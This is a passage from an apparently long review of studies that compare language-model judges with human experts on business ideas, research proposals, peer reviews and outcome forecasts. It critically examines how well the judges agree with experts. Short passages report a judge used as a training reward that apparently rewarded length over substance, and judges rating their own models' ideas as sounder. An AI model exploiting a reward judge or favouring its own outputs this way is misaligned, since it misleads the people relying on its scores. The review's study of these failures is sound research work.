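Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores of nine individual experts from the competition. For each expert, they edited the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using a few of that expert's scores. They then counted how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert on other proposals.

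| Criterion | Exact match before editing | Mean exact match over all editing steps | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2% | 36.4% | 20–25% |
| Market size | 20.2% | 34.5% | 25% |
| Specificity | 29.7% | 33.4% | 20–25% |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7% | 9.9% | 20–25% |
| Need validity | 4.1% | 6.1% | 25% |
| Innovativeness | 1.2% | 4.1% | 17–20% |

The last column shows how often a scorer who picked at random would match an expert. It gives ranges because Lin and colleagues take their criteria from the 2025 competition but don't print the scales, and the 2025 scales have an extra score of 0 on the first four criteria of the rubric. Including the 0 makes little difference, since agreement on the same three criteria is far below random guessing with or without it.

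Lin and colleagues explain the gap between the top three criteria and the bottom three by arguing that a reader can judge technical validity, market size and specificity mainly from the proposal's text, whereas the other three need outside knowledge, reasoning about markets or value judgements. Market size fits poorly in the first group, and Lin and colleagues seem to have thought so too. In describing the data, they list it with innovativeness and competitive advantage as criteria that often require outside knowledge and personal judgement. They group it with the text-based criteria only when they discuss the results.

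The figures before editing support their explanation better. Specificity was the only criterion on which the unedited model beat a random guess, and it also depends most clearly on the text. Technical validity and market size overtook it only after editing, gaining 26 and 21 percentage points at the best editing step, compared with 8 for specificity. The model may simply have learned the score each expert gives most often. If an expert gives most ideas a 2 for market size, a model that has learned to predict a 2 will often be right without using any knowledge of markets.

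The lowest figures need another explanation, because a model with no useful information should do about as well as random guessing. To do much worse, it has to make consistent errors, such as regularly scoring ideas too high or too low. If the experts gave 96% of ideas a 2 or a 3 for innovativeness and the model always answered 4, it could match at most 4% of their scores, even though it would be within two points of the experts on those 96%.

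The size of the errors also suggests an offset. Before editing, 54% of the model's scores were off by two or more points. On a four-level scale, random guesses would be off by that much at most half the time, and usually less, though the limit is higher on the longer scales. How often the model matched the human scores also depended heavily on the expert. Without editing, it matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. This gap could arise if the model was about as lenient as the first expert and far more lenient or strict than the second.

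Missing scores could also have lowered the results, if the researchers counted unscored ideas as mismatches. But missing scores can't explain why the model matched more of the scores for market size (34%) than for need validity (6%). Under the 2025 rules, business raters reached market size only after need validity, so market size should have had at least as many missing scores.

The experts' own consistency is another standard for judging these percentages. In the retest described earlier, experts repeated 37.5% of their scores, barely more than the model's 36% for technical validity. However, the experts' other scores moved by only one point, whereas the edited model still missed by two or more points 42% of the time. The experts were therefore much more consistent than the exact-match figures suggest. The retest results aren't broken down by criterion, so we can't tell whether experts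 change their minds more about need than about feasibility.

### Larger models reverse the order

Hirota and colleagues ran a similar test with larger models and different measures. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the rubric and some examples scored by other experts, then compared its scores with those of an expert whose scores it had not seen. They did the same with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and also checked how many of the ideas in an expert's top half were in the model's top half. Random ranking would match about half of them. The criteria below follow the order of Lin and colleagues' results.

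| Criterion | GPT-5 mini's alpha with an expert | Share of an expert's top half that Qwen3 also chose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | −0.042 | 46% |
| Market size | 0.048 | 49% |
| Specificity | −0.083 | 59% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.028 | 66% |
| Need validity | 0.189 | 61% |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 68% |

Innovativeness has moved from last in Lin and colleagues' order to first, and technical validity is at or near the bottom. The rank correlation with their order is −0.71 for GPT-5 mini and −0.94 for Qwen3. With only six criteria, a correlation of −0.71 could arise by chance, but −0.94 is unlikely to.

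The models differ in size and saw different examples, but the differences between the measures could by themselves produce much of the reversal. When an expert gives nearly every idea the same score, a model can easily match the scores exactly but will struggle to do well on the other two measures. This may be true of technical validity, since the filter removes the vaguest ideas before scoring. Innovativeness has more levels and probably a wider spread of scores, so exact matches are rarer, but the ideas have a real order for the model to reproduce.

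These results count against a simple rule that models do best when the answer is in the text. Under that rule, specificity should be the easiest criterion for GPT-5 mini, but it has the lowest alpha of the six. GPT-5 mini did best on a criterion that requires knowledge of existing products. The experts also agreed most consistently on that criterion, so the model had a more stable standard to match. Its alpha there was still a modest 0.235, below the experts' own 0.33 and 0.46. On need validity, GPT-5 mini seems to do better than the experts, whose alphas were −0.23 and 0.05, but that comparison is shaky because GPT-5 mini's figure isn't split by field, and differences between fields can raise alpha.

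Judges that had only the rubric, without any examples, did worse still, with alphas near zero on many criteria. The rubric describes a 3 for innovativeness as a use the rater hadn't thought of but doesn't find particularly exciting, and a model can't know what a given expert has thought of or finds exciting. *Evaluating creative output with generative artificial intelligence* similarly found that GPT-4 reached moderate agreement with expert ratings of ideas only when its prompt included both a framework for the evaluation and examples from across the range of quality.

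This matters for benchmarks such as *MBA*, which compares systems by one model's scores on the PBIG criteria. All systems are scored by the same standard, but the model could rank them differently than experts would.

### Ranking teams instead of ideas

The 2025 competition also compared whole teams, which is easier because errors on individual ideas can cancel out. Hirota and colleagues had three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3) judge the teams' ideas. To limit the effects of chance, they ran each model five times and showed paired ideas in both orders. In language processing, the models and the human raters picked the same winning team on all of the six criteria except market size. They also agreed on five of six in computer science, but disagreed on all six in materials chemistry.

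The agreement on market size in computer science is doubtful. The published tables list the same three teams with identical scores for the models and for people, which looks like a copying error. In the other two fields, models and people chose different winners on market size.

Hirota and colleagues attribute the materials chemistry result to the specialised knowledge the field demands. But the human raters gave the leading teams there nearly equal scores. On innovativeness, for instance, the top three had 1,017, 1,009 and 1,002 points, so a few different ratings might have changed the winner.

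Other evidence suggests that models can cope with specialised topics. *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) compared a model and a crowd of online workers with expert juries on 104 ideas from climate change contests, some more specialised than others. The crowd matched the juries less well on more specialised topics, while the model matched them about equally well on all topics. The model also came closer to the juries when it ranked ideas than when it rated them one by one. However, the juries judged overall quality, so the model could have matched their verdicts without sharing their view of feasibility or demand.

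### Pitches to television investors

The clearest evidence that models struggle with market size comes from a study of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme where entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski, 2026) had several OpenAI models grade pitch transcripts on eight criteria from the Critical Factor Assessment, a framework the Canadian Innovation Centre developed to evaluate new ventures. Three university students, trained to use the same rubric, graded 31 of the pitches.

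Katcharovski reports that GPT-4.1-mini's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.909 with the students' mean, while two students correlated at only 0.465. This is an unmatched comparison of the kind described earlier. The pooling formula gives a rough idea of how well another student would have matched the same three-person mean:

| Criterion | One student with another | Another student with the mean of three (estimate) | GPT-4.1-mini with the mean of three |
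|---|---|---|---|
| Features and benefits | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Readiness for market | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Barriers to entry | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Customer adoption | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Supply chain | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Total of all eight | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

GPT-4.1-mini is ahead of the students on five of these six criteria in the original comparison, but on only three in the fairer one. The thesis labels the two remaining criteria differently in different tables, so their human and model figures may not refer to the same thing. The sixth criterion is also labelled inconsistently, and the table above uses "market size", following the rubric and the thesis's comparison with the students.

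The pattern roughly fits the text-based explanation. Entrepreneurs usually say in the pitch whether the product is finished and who has tested it, so a judge can look for evidence of readiness. They may also mention a patent, which bears on barriers to entry. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether the market is large enough for rapid growth. The students still agreed fairly well about this, perhaps because they knew the kinds of product from everyday life. With 31 pitches, the model's correlation of 0.17 could reflect a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5, but even 0.5 is below the estimate for another student.

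GPT-4.1-mini's correlation with the students' mean total score is suspiciously high. If two students' total scores correlate at 0.465, a judge that perfectly predicted what the students' scores have in common would be expected to correlate at about 0.85 with the mean of three students, and GPT-4.1-mini exceeded that. Luck probably played a part, since Katcharovski tested four models on the same few pitches and highlighted the one with the highest correlation. The other three models' correlations were between 0.79 and 0.85, still well above the estimated 0.58 for another student. These models may therefore be good at predicting how trained students grade a pitch overall, but the students were not investors.

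*Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski and Maxwell, 2025), an earlier version of the work, converted the letter grades to numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4's grades were on average 3.2 points higher than the students' for supply chain, 2.5 for barriers to entry and 1.6 for features and benefits. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.49. GPT-4's grades may have been higher because it made favourable assumptions about details that the edited broadcast left out.

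Katcharovski and Maxwell also gave GPT-4 each of the 31 transcripts without the framework and asked whether an investor should fund the company. Its answers matched the investors' decisions 58% of the time. The published rates imply that 18 of the 31 companies got a deal, so answering "deal" every time would have done equally well. GPT-4 recommended funding 8 of the 13 companies that the investors had turned down.

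A separate statistical model, trained on other pitches, did better. It combined GPT-4's grades on individual criteria with the amount of money requested and the share of the company on offer, and it matched 77% of the decisions, six more pitches than GPT-4's own verdict. This suggests that the grades contain useful information about what investors will do, even though GPT-4 did not use it well in its own verdict. However, the statistical model had learned from past decisions how much weight to give each piece of information, which GPT-4 had no chance to do.

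### Investors and business experts

Studies that compare models with professional investors tend to report one overall figure. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. It is hard to say whether this is high without a human baseline.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that the model and the investors could have agreed because they share the same biases. In their own study, they therefore tested predictions against how much money ventures later raised.

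A model judge can agree with business experts more than the experts agree with each other. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had experts write 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, such as how to involve a works council in a German personnel matter. Six models answered each question. Two experts gave every answer five rubric scores, checked it against a list of requirements written by the question's author, and ranked the answers. DeepSeek v4-Pro then evaluated the answers in the same way.

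The researchers compared the judge with one expert at a time, so its agreement with experts can be fairly compared with the experts' agreement with each other. Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and an expert's was 0.47, compared with 0.34 between two experts. The figures were 0.48 and 0.35 for rankings based on the rubric, and 0.51 and 0.43 for those based on the checklist. The experts agreed most on the checklist, where the author had already specified what a good answer should contain, and the gap between the two figures was smallest there. There are no separate figures for the judge on each of the five rubric scores, which range from sound reasoning to knowledge of local rules.

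Arnal and colleagues regard the judge's lead as an artefact, because the judge gave strong models higher scores than the experts did and weak models lower ones. Its average rubric scores ran from 2.72 for the weakest model to 4.54 for the strongest, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. But stretching scores doesn't change their order, so it can't by itself raise a rank correlation. A simpler explanation is that each expert's ranking contains some personal taste and error, so a consistent judge that tracks what the experts have in common can agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. A company using this judge would probably put the six models in a sensible order, but would see a gap between the best and the worst about two thirds larger than the experts did.

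## Can models judge the novelty and soundness of research?

To judge whether a research proposal is novel, a scorer has to know the published work as well as the proposal, just as a scorer of business ideas has to know the market. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes machine-learning proposals. One of its proposals deals with software assistants that accept jobs they can't do, such as grouping customers by age without access to their ages. The proposed remedy is to list the tools, data and permissions that each request needs, check the list against an inventory, and refuse the request if anything is missing.

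A reader can tell from the proposal whether it explains this check clearly, but not whether the check is new. When Liu, Tao and colleagues gave the same problem to seven other systems, five proposed essentially the same check. The check fails if the software misreads a request or the inventory is out of date, so judging soundness takes technical work to decide how serious those weaknesses are. To judge significance, a reviewer needs a view of the field, including how often assistants make this mistake and whether other researchers would build on a solution.

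### What counts as novel

A judge can compare a proposal only with papers it learned in training or receives with the task. For their main novelty score, Liu, Tao and colleagues supply the most closely related papers and ask for a score from 1 (essentially the same mechanism as an existing paper) to 10 (strongly distinct from all of them). They also devised a stricter test of whether an idea was easy to guess:

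1. A judge reads the problem and the three nearest earlier papers, but not the proposal, and works out up to three solutions.
2. The judge then reads the proposal and checks whether any of those solutions already reaches its central mechanism.
3. The proposal gets 0 for a trivial combination, one third for a routine extension, and two thirds for a step that every solution missed. It gets 1 if that step also runs against what the earlier papers would lead people to expect.

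IdeaScientist averaged 35.7% on this test, close to the score for a routine extension.

A third measure covers only whether the proposal adapts a mechanism from a different kind of problem. Which system looks most original can depend on the measure. On the main score, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, was slightly ahead of the trained version of IdeaScientist (68.3% against 67.3%). On the third measure, IdeaScientist led by 70.9% to 17.0%, which put it well ahead on the novelty average. This lead comes from a criterion modelled on IdeaScientist's own method, since the researchers built the system to borrow mechanisms from other fields.

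*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides novelty differently. Its judges score "conceptual novelty", which is whether an idea opens up an inspiring new line of thought, without looking at any literature, and they score "literature novelty" against retrieved papers. An idea can score well on conceptual novelty even if someone has already published its core mechanism. A judge can also score literature novelty too high if the search misses the closest paper.

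### Experts and judges on the same proposals

InsightPro is a database that condenses about 256,000 AI papers into short findings and open problems, which a model can use to generate ideas. To check their judges, Liu, Yang and colleagues had three experts score 72 ideas for contribution, importance, soundness, two kinds of novelty, and overall quality. The ideas came from six systems, with one idea per system in each of 12 research areas.

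Averaged over the six criteria, the correlation between experts was 0.57. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, while Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, had 0.43. GPT-6 Astra matched the correlation between experts on every criterion except soundness, where the experts agreed least with each other and every judge also did worst. The researchers conclude that the result supports using GPT-6 Astra as a judge.

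Liu, Tao and colleagues ran a similar check in October 2026, with two experts and 50 proposals from nine systems. Across seven criteria, the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the best three judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

In the same month, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, reported less favourable results for models. They collected 70 one-page proposals, a first version and a revision from each of 35 student teams. Human reviewers and four mostly older models scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth of application, soundness and overall quality.

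| Study | Items | Human figure | Judges' figure | Judges compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas | 0.57, one expert with another | 0.43 to 0.59 | Three experts, separately or averaged |
| *IdeaScientist* | 50 proposals | 0.56, one expert with another | 0.51 to 0.59 (best three) | Average of two experts |
| *Beyond Better Ideas* | 70 proposals | 0.58, one reviewer with the panel average | 0.28 to 0.46 | Panel average |

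None of these comparisons is clearly matched. In the IdeaScientist study, the pooling formula suggests that another expert would have correlated with the two experts' average at about 0.63, so the best model judges probably did somewhat worse than a person would. Liu, Yang and colleagues don't say whether they compared GPT-6 Astra with each expert or with the average of all three. If they used the average, another expert would have reached about 0.67, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 0.59.

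The student study probably has the opposite problem. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues appear to have included each reviewer's own score in the panel average, which raises the human figure. With three reviewers per proposal, even reviewers who didn't agree at all would correlate with such an average at about 0.58, the figure in the paper. With five reviewers, 0.58 would imply a correlation of only about 0.17 between two people, and a reviewer outside the panel would correlate with its average at about 0.29. The best model judges, at 0.42 and 0.46, would then agree with the panel more closely than a person would. The researchers' conclusion that a clear gap remains between models and people may therefore be wrong.

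The experts in the InsightPro study also had less information than the judges. They saw only the task and the idea, while the study's scoring rules give a judge retrieved papers when it scores contribution, importance and soundness. Some disagreements could therefore have occurred because the judge was given a relevant paper that the expert didn't know.

### Clarity and novelty change places

In the student study, the model judges' scores and rankings of the proposals were closest to people's on clarity. Most models had more difficulty with novelty and feasibility, as we would expect from the four kinds of criteria.

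*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) found that language models agreed with researchers more often on novelty than on clarity. Two researchers ranked four machine-written proposals on each of 10 topics, and their rankings were compared with the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model picked the same winner as a researcher, or agreed on a tie, in 73–78% of comparisons for novelty but only 48–50% for clarity.

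Much of this difference comes from ties. One of the two researchers called many more ties than the other. On clarity, they gave the same verdict only 20% of the time, although they never picked opposite winners. Agreement on novelty was also easier because the comparisons were lopsided. Each was between InsightAgents, the researchers' own system, and one of three rivals, and neither person nor model preferred the rival's proposal on novelty more than 7% of the time. A judge that always chose InsightAgents would very rarely have contradicted people, even with no knowledge of the literature.

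However, the models judged clarity less consistently than novelty. When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on clarity about a quarter of the time, compared with about an eighth for novelty. The two models also agreed with each other less often on clarity.

The results probably conflict in part because student proposals vary more in clarity than those written by language models. Experts may have disagreed about the specificity of the patent ideas for the same reason. If so, clarity is easy to judge only when some items are unclear.

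### Soundness depends on how much a proposal explains

To test what their soundness scores measured, Liu, Yang and colleagues had each idea written up twice. The short version, called an Idea Card, states the problem, the proposed mechanism and how it might fail. The long version, called a Research Blueprint, keeps the core idea but adds technical detail, a worked example and a fuller plan for testing it. For ideas from a team of six cooperating agents, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the short version to 4.08 for the long one. Scores for importance fell slightly, and scores for contribution hardly changed.

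The researchers conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is. This isn't necessarily a bias, because their rubric includes the clarity of key assumptions, which a longer text can improve. Writing the longer version may also have fixed real gaps in the argument. Still, short and long proposals can't be fairly compared on soundness, even if a judge matches experts well on proposals of similar length. Literature novelty scores also rose with the longer version, probably because more detail makes it easier to see how an idea differs from earlier work.

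Soundness scores also depended heavily on which model did the judging. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored ideas that each of them had written with the same six-agent method:

| Ideas written by | Soundness according to GPT-6 Astra | Soundness according to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.28 | 3.87 |

Each model rated its own ideas as sounder than other ideas. Each also scored its own ideas higher on contribution, importance and conceptual novelty, but by at most 0.17 points, compared with 0.65 points for GPT-6 Astra on soundness. Perhaps each model gives higher soundness scores to arguments that resemble those it would produce.

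The test against human experts could not have revealed this preference, because GPT-6 Astra had written all 72 ideas and shifting every score by the same amount does not change a correlation. No expert scored Claude Opus 5.5's ideas, so it is unclear which judge was closer to human opinion about them.

In the student study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B gave soundness scores fairly close to the reviewers' average but were much worse at telling stronger proposals from weaker ones. Over all criteria, Qwen's scores differed from the panel average by 0.58 points, compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer. But its rankings of proposals addressing the same question had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the panel's. It picked the panel's favourite 30% of the time, about as often as a random choice would with three or four proposals per question.

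### Are these studies large and independent enough?

The studies are too small to rank the criteria reliably. On a single criterion, a correlation of 0.59 over 72 ideas has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.72, and a correlation of 0.56 over 50 proposals has one from about 0.33 to 0.73. The true uncertainty is larger, because two or three experts can't represent a whole field and some of the items are related, such as the student study's 70 proposals, which are 35 pairs of drafts. A difference of 0.02 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts is therefore almost no evidence of which would do better with another panel.

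InsightPro, IdeaScientist and InsightAgents also each validate judges that the researchers needed to evaluate their own system. This gives the researchers a reason to accept a figure close to the human one as good enough, though it doesn't make the correlations wrong. It also influences which items they test. For example, all the ideas used to validate InsightPro's judge came from one strong model, while the paper's main results compare ideas from five models of very different ability.

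Liu, Tao and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B both as the main judge of their system's proposals and to provide rewards during training. When they tested the judge, they found almost no bias towards proposals from its own family of models. But training can exploit weaknesses that a test on ordinary proposals doesn't reveal. In one early experiment, they rewarded part of the system whenever the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer. The answers grew longer and more elaborate, the reward rose to about 0.83, and training then repeatedly collapsed. They suspect that the judge was rewarding length regardless of substance, and they dropped this form of reward.

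Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, who had no system of their own to promote, found that GPT-4.1 favoured proposals from student teams that had worked with an AI assistant, while human reviewers did not. The reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals and the others the same average score, 3.61, whereas GPT-4.1 gave them 3.90 and 3.76 respectively. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers differed most on breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

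If this is a real preference, a model judge could make AI assistance look helpful when people see no benefit. But the two groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may instead have preferred the questions that the AI-assisted teams got. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the reviewers also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

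According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, RQ-Bench showed that models and experts can prefer different research questions, and SoundnessBench examined models' tendency to be too optimistic about whether a method is sound. Even perfect agreement with experts would not show whether an idea works in practice.

### Scores for finished papers

Finished papers give a judge more to check than proposals do, because they contain methods and results. Some computer science conferences also publish their reviews, which provides thousands of human scores for comparison. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting, describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a system built on such data. Its developers calibrated it on reviews from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and found that its scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers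 agreed with each other.

This result covers scores in general, so it doesn't show whether the system judges soundness better than novelty. The closest evidence on a single criterion comes from another conference, AAAI-26, whose organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors. That is encouraging for soundness, but a model that identifies errors well may still give different soundness scores from human reviewers.

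Published reviews are also becoming a less reliable record of human opinion. An AI detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as written entirely by AI and found signs of AI use in more than half. Detectors make mistakes, but if these figures are roughly right, testing a judge on recent reviews partly compares it with other language models.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that matching human scores is a poor test of a reviewer because it doesn't show whether the criticisms are useful. They had expert scientists assess every point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2's reviews were at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

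The Stanford system's results also look different when it is tested on its criticisms. On the CMU team's benchmark of 78 papers, 59.8% of the Stanford system's points counted as good, compared with 95.5% for the team's own tool. But the Stanford system made 11.1 points per paper and the CMU tool only 4.7, so the Stanford system produced about 6.6 good points and 4.5 bad ones per paper, while the CMU tool produced about 4.5 good points and hardly any bad ones. An author might prefer the longer list, while an editor who has to check every point might prefer the shorter one. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) likewise argues that what matters is which criticisms hold up when checked against the evidence.

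### Better reviews without matching scores

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole reviews of 124 papers that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they go to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

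*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers, with no other tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then ranked the human and AI reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, including theory, methods and sources, and scored each from 0 to 10. It made every comparison in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

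The AI reviews won by wide margins in every area. They contained no invented sources and about a third as many wrong claims as the human reviews. The judge was itself a language model and might have favoured another model's writing style, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews that they had rewritten in the AI's style. Three former journal editors compared 10 of the pairs without knowing which reviews came from the AI, and they mostly preferred the AI reviews too.

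There are several objections to this study:

- The human evidence is thin. The editors made 30 judgements, but these covered only 10 pairs of reviews.
- GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the papers, so it could have rewarded confident criticism that was wrong. When it later received the full papers, however, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.
- King and Worthington didn't measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.
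- Earlier comparisons disagree. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. These studies used different models and ordinary journal reviews, which may explain some of the conflict.

The study also can't show whether a model reproduces reviewers' scores. RapidPeer told its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular journal's standard. Their task was to write comments, and the researchers tested which comments were better.

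A better reviewer may agree less with other reviewers' scores, for example by giving a low soundness score to a paper with an error that the others all missed.

Models may also undervalue novel work, because it often contradicts what they have learned. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) explores this with a mathematical model of publishing in which an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and accepts dissenting papers with a fixed probability, whether or not they are right. If that probability is low enough, the published literature ends up repeating the AI's answer, even if people wrote all the papers. The result depends on the assumption that correct dissenting papers are no more persuasive than mistaken ones. Researchers could test that assumption by giving AI reviewers matched pairs of dissenting papers, one correct and one subtly wrong, and comparing how often the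 reviewers recommend each.

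## How do models compare when the outcome is uncertain?

Reviewers who score a proposal's expected effectiveness are making a forecast, as are investors who score a start-up. Once the outcome is known, researchers can check whether a model gave the same rating or probability as people did, or whether it predicted what happened.

A judge can fail to reproduce human judgements because it predicts outcomes better than people do. Suppose a panel gives each of ten products a 50% chance of finding a buyer within a year, a judge gives each of them 80%, and eight find a buyer. The judge differed from the panel by 30 percentage points on every product, but its estimate matched the share that found a buyer.

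### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Of all the events to which they give a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. The *Brier score* grades each forecast separately:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the ten-product example, the panel averages 0.25 and the judge 0.16.

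A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who knew that an event had exactly a 70% chance would still get a Brier score of 0.49 three times in ten (lower is better). Good calibration isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, either. If half of 100 products succeed, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Another forecaster might give 80% to 50 products, of which 40 succeed, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 succeed. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0.25.

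Most studies of ideas and ventures collect ratings, rankings or choices instead of probabilities, so they can show whether a judge picks winners but not whether it is calibrated.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a new way to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers had already scored the ideas from 1 to 10. A pool of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether the ideas came from experts or the AI system.

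| Criterion | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the experts' ideas on every criterion, but ended up scoring lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than the experts' scores, although the final difference could be due to chance.

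The early scores also poorly predicted the later scores of individual ideas. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and later scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for expert ideas. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.09. Noise in the reviewers' scores would also have weakened any real relationship.

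Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked how good the paper would be if it did. Afterwards they looked at the results and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. Changes to the experiments explain little of the fall. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the result is the same without these projects.

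The final scores are still human ratings, although the reviewers could see the experimental results. The study did not test a model judge, but a judge that matched the early scores would have preferred the AI ideas, a preference the experiments did not support. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a model that ranked ideas in the preceding study agreed with reviewers 53.3% of the time. This is close to the 56.1% agreement among reviewers, but random choices would have reached 50%.

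### Which of two ideas will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested prediction directly by describing two methods and asking which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs of methods from conference papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs with known winners, and let it search for related papers. To prevent it from remembering results, they required at least one method in each test pair to have been published after the model's training data ended. They also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to predict 45 of the pairs.

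| Forecaster, on the same 45 pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |

The trained model judged seven more pairs correctly than the majority vote and two more than the best experts. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The researchers picked the best experts by their results on these same pairs, which inflates the experts' accuracy. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which no people attempted, the model was right 77% of the time.

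Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The 69% figure assumes that the majority includes each person's own vote, as it appears to here. The experts' majority was also right no more often than a coin toss, so matching it would be a poor goal for a judge.

Models without this training may do better than Wen and colleagues conclude. They rated these models no better than random guessing because GPT-4.1 got only 51.9% right and stronger reasoning models did about the same. But the researchers showed each pair to the model in both orders and counted a changed verdict as wrong, while people saw each pair once. Under this rule, a model that guessed separately each time would get only 25% of pairs right. If GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs, for example, 51.9% overall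 would mean it got 65% of the others right.

The gain from training is still large, and it came from learning which methods had won, without any human ratings of the ideas. The trained model also correctly judged 63.6% of comparisons between the executed ideas from Si and colleagues' project, whose results had never appeared online.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the winner 77.1% of the time after training on pairs from public leaderboards, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Before training, models of that size scored 30% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, so answers that were unusable or changed with the order of the ideas probably counted as errors. There is no human accuracy figure for these pairs. The training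 and test ideas in the main experiment came from the same years, so the models may have learned some of the results before the study began.

### Ventures that were still raising money

Predicting which start-ups will attract money gives a similar result. In the study by Csaszar and colleagues described earlier, models ranked 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every possible pair in both orders and choosing the project more likely to succeed. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers recruited online, and had three investors with MBA training rank all the projects under supervision, without access to technology.

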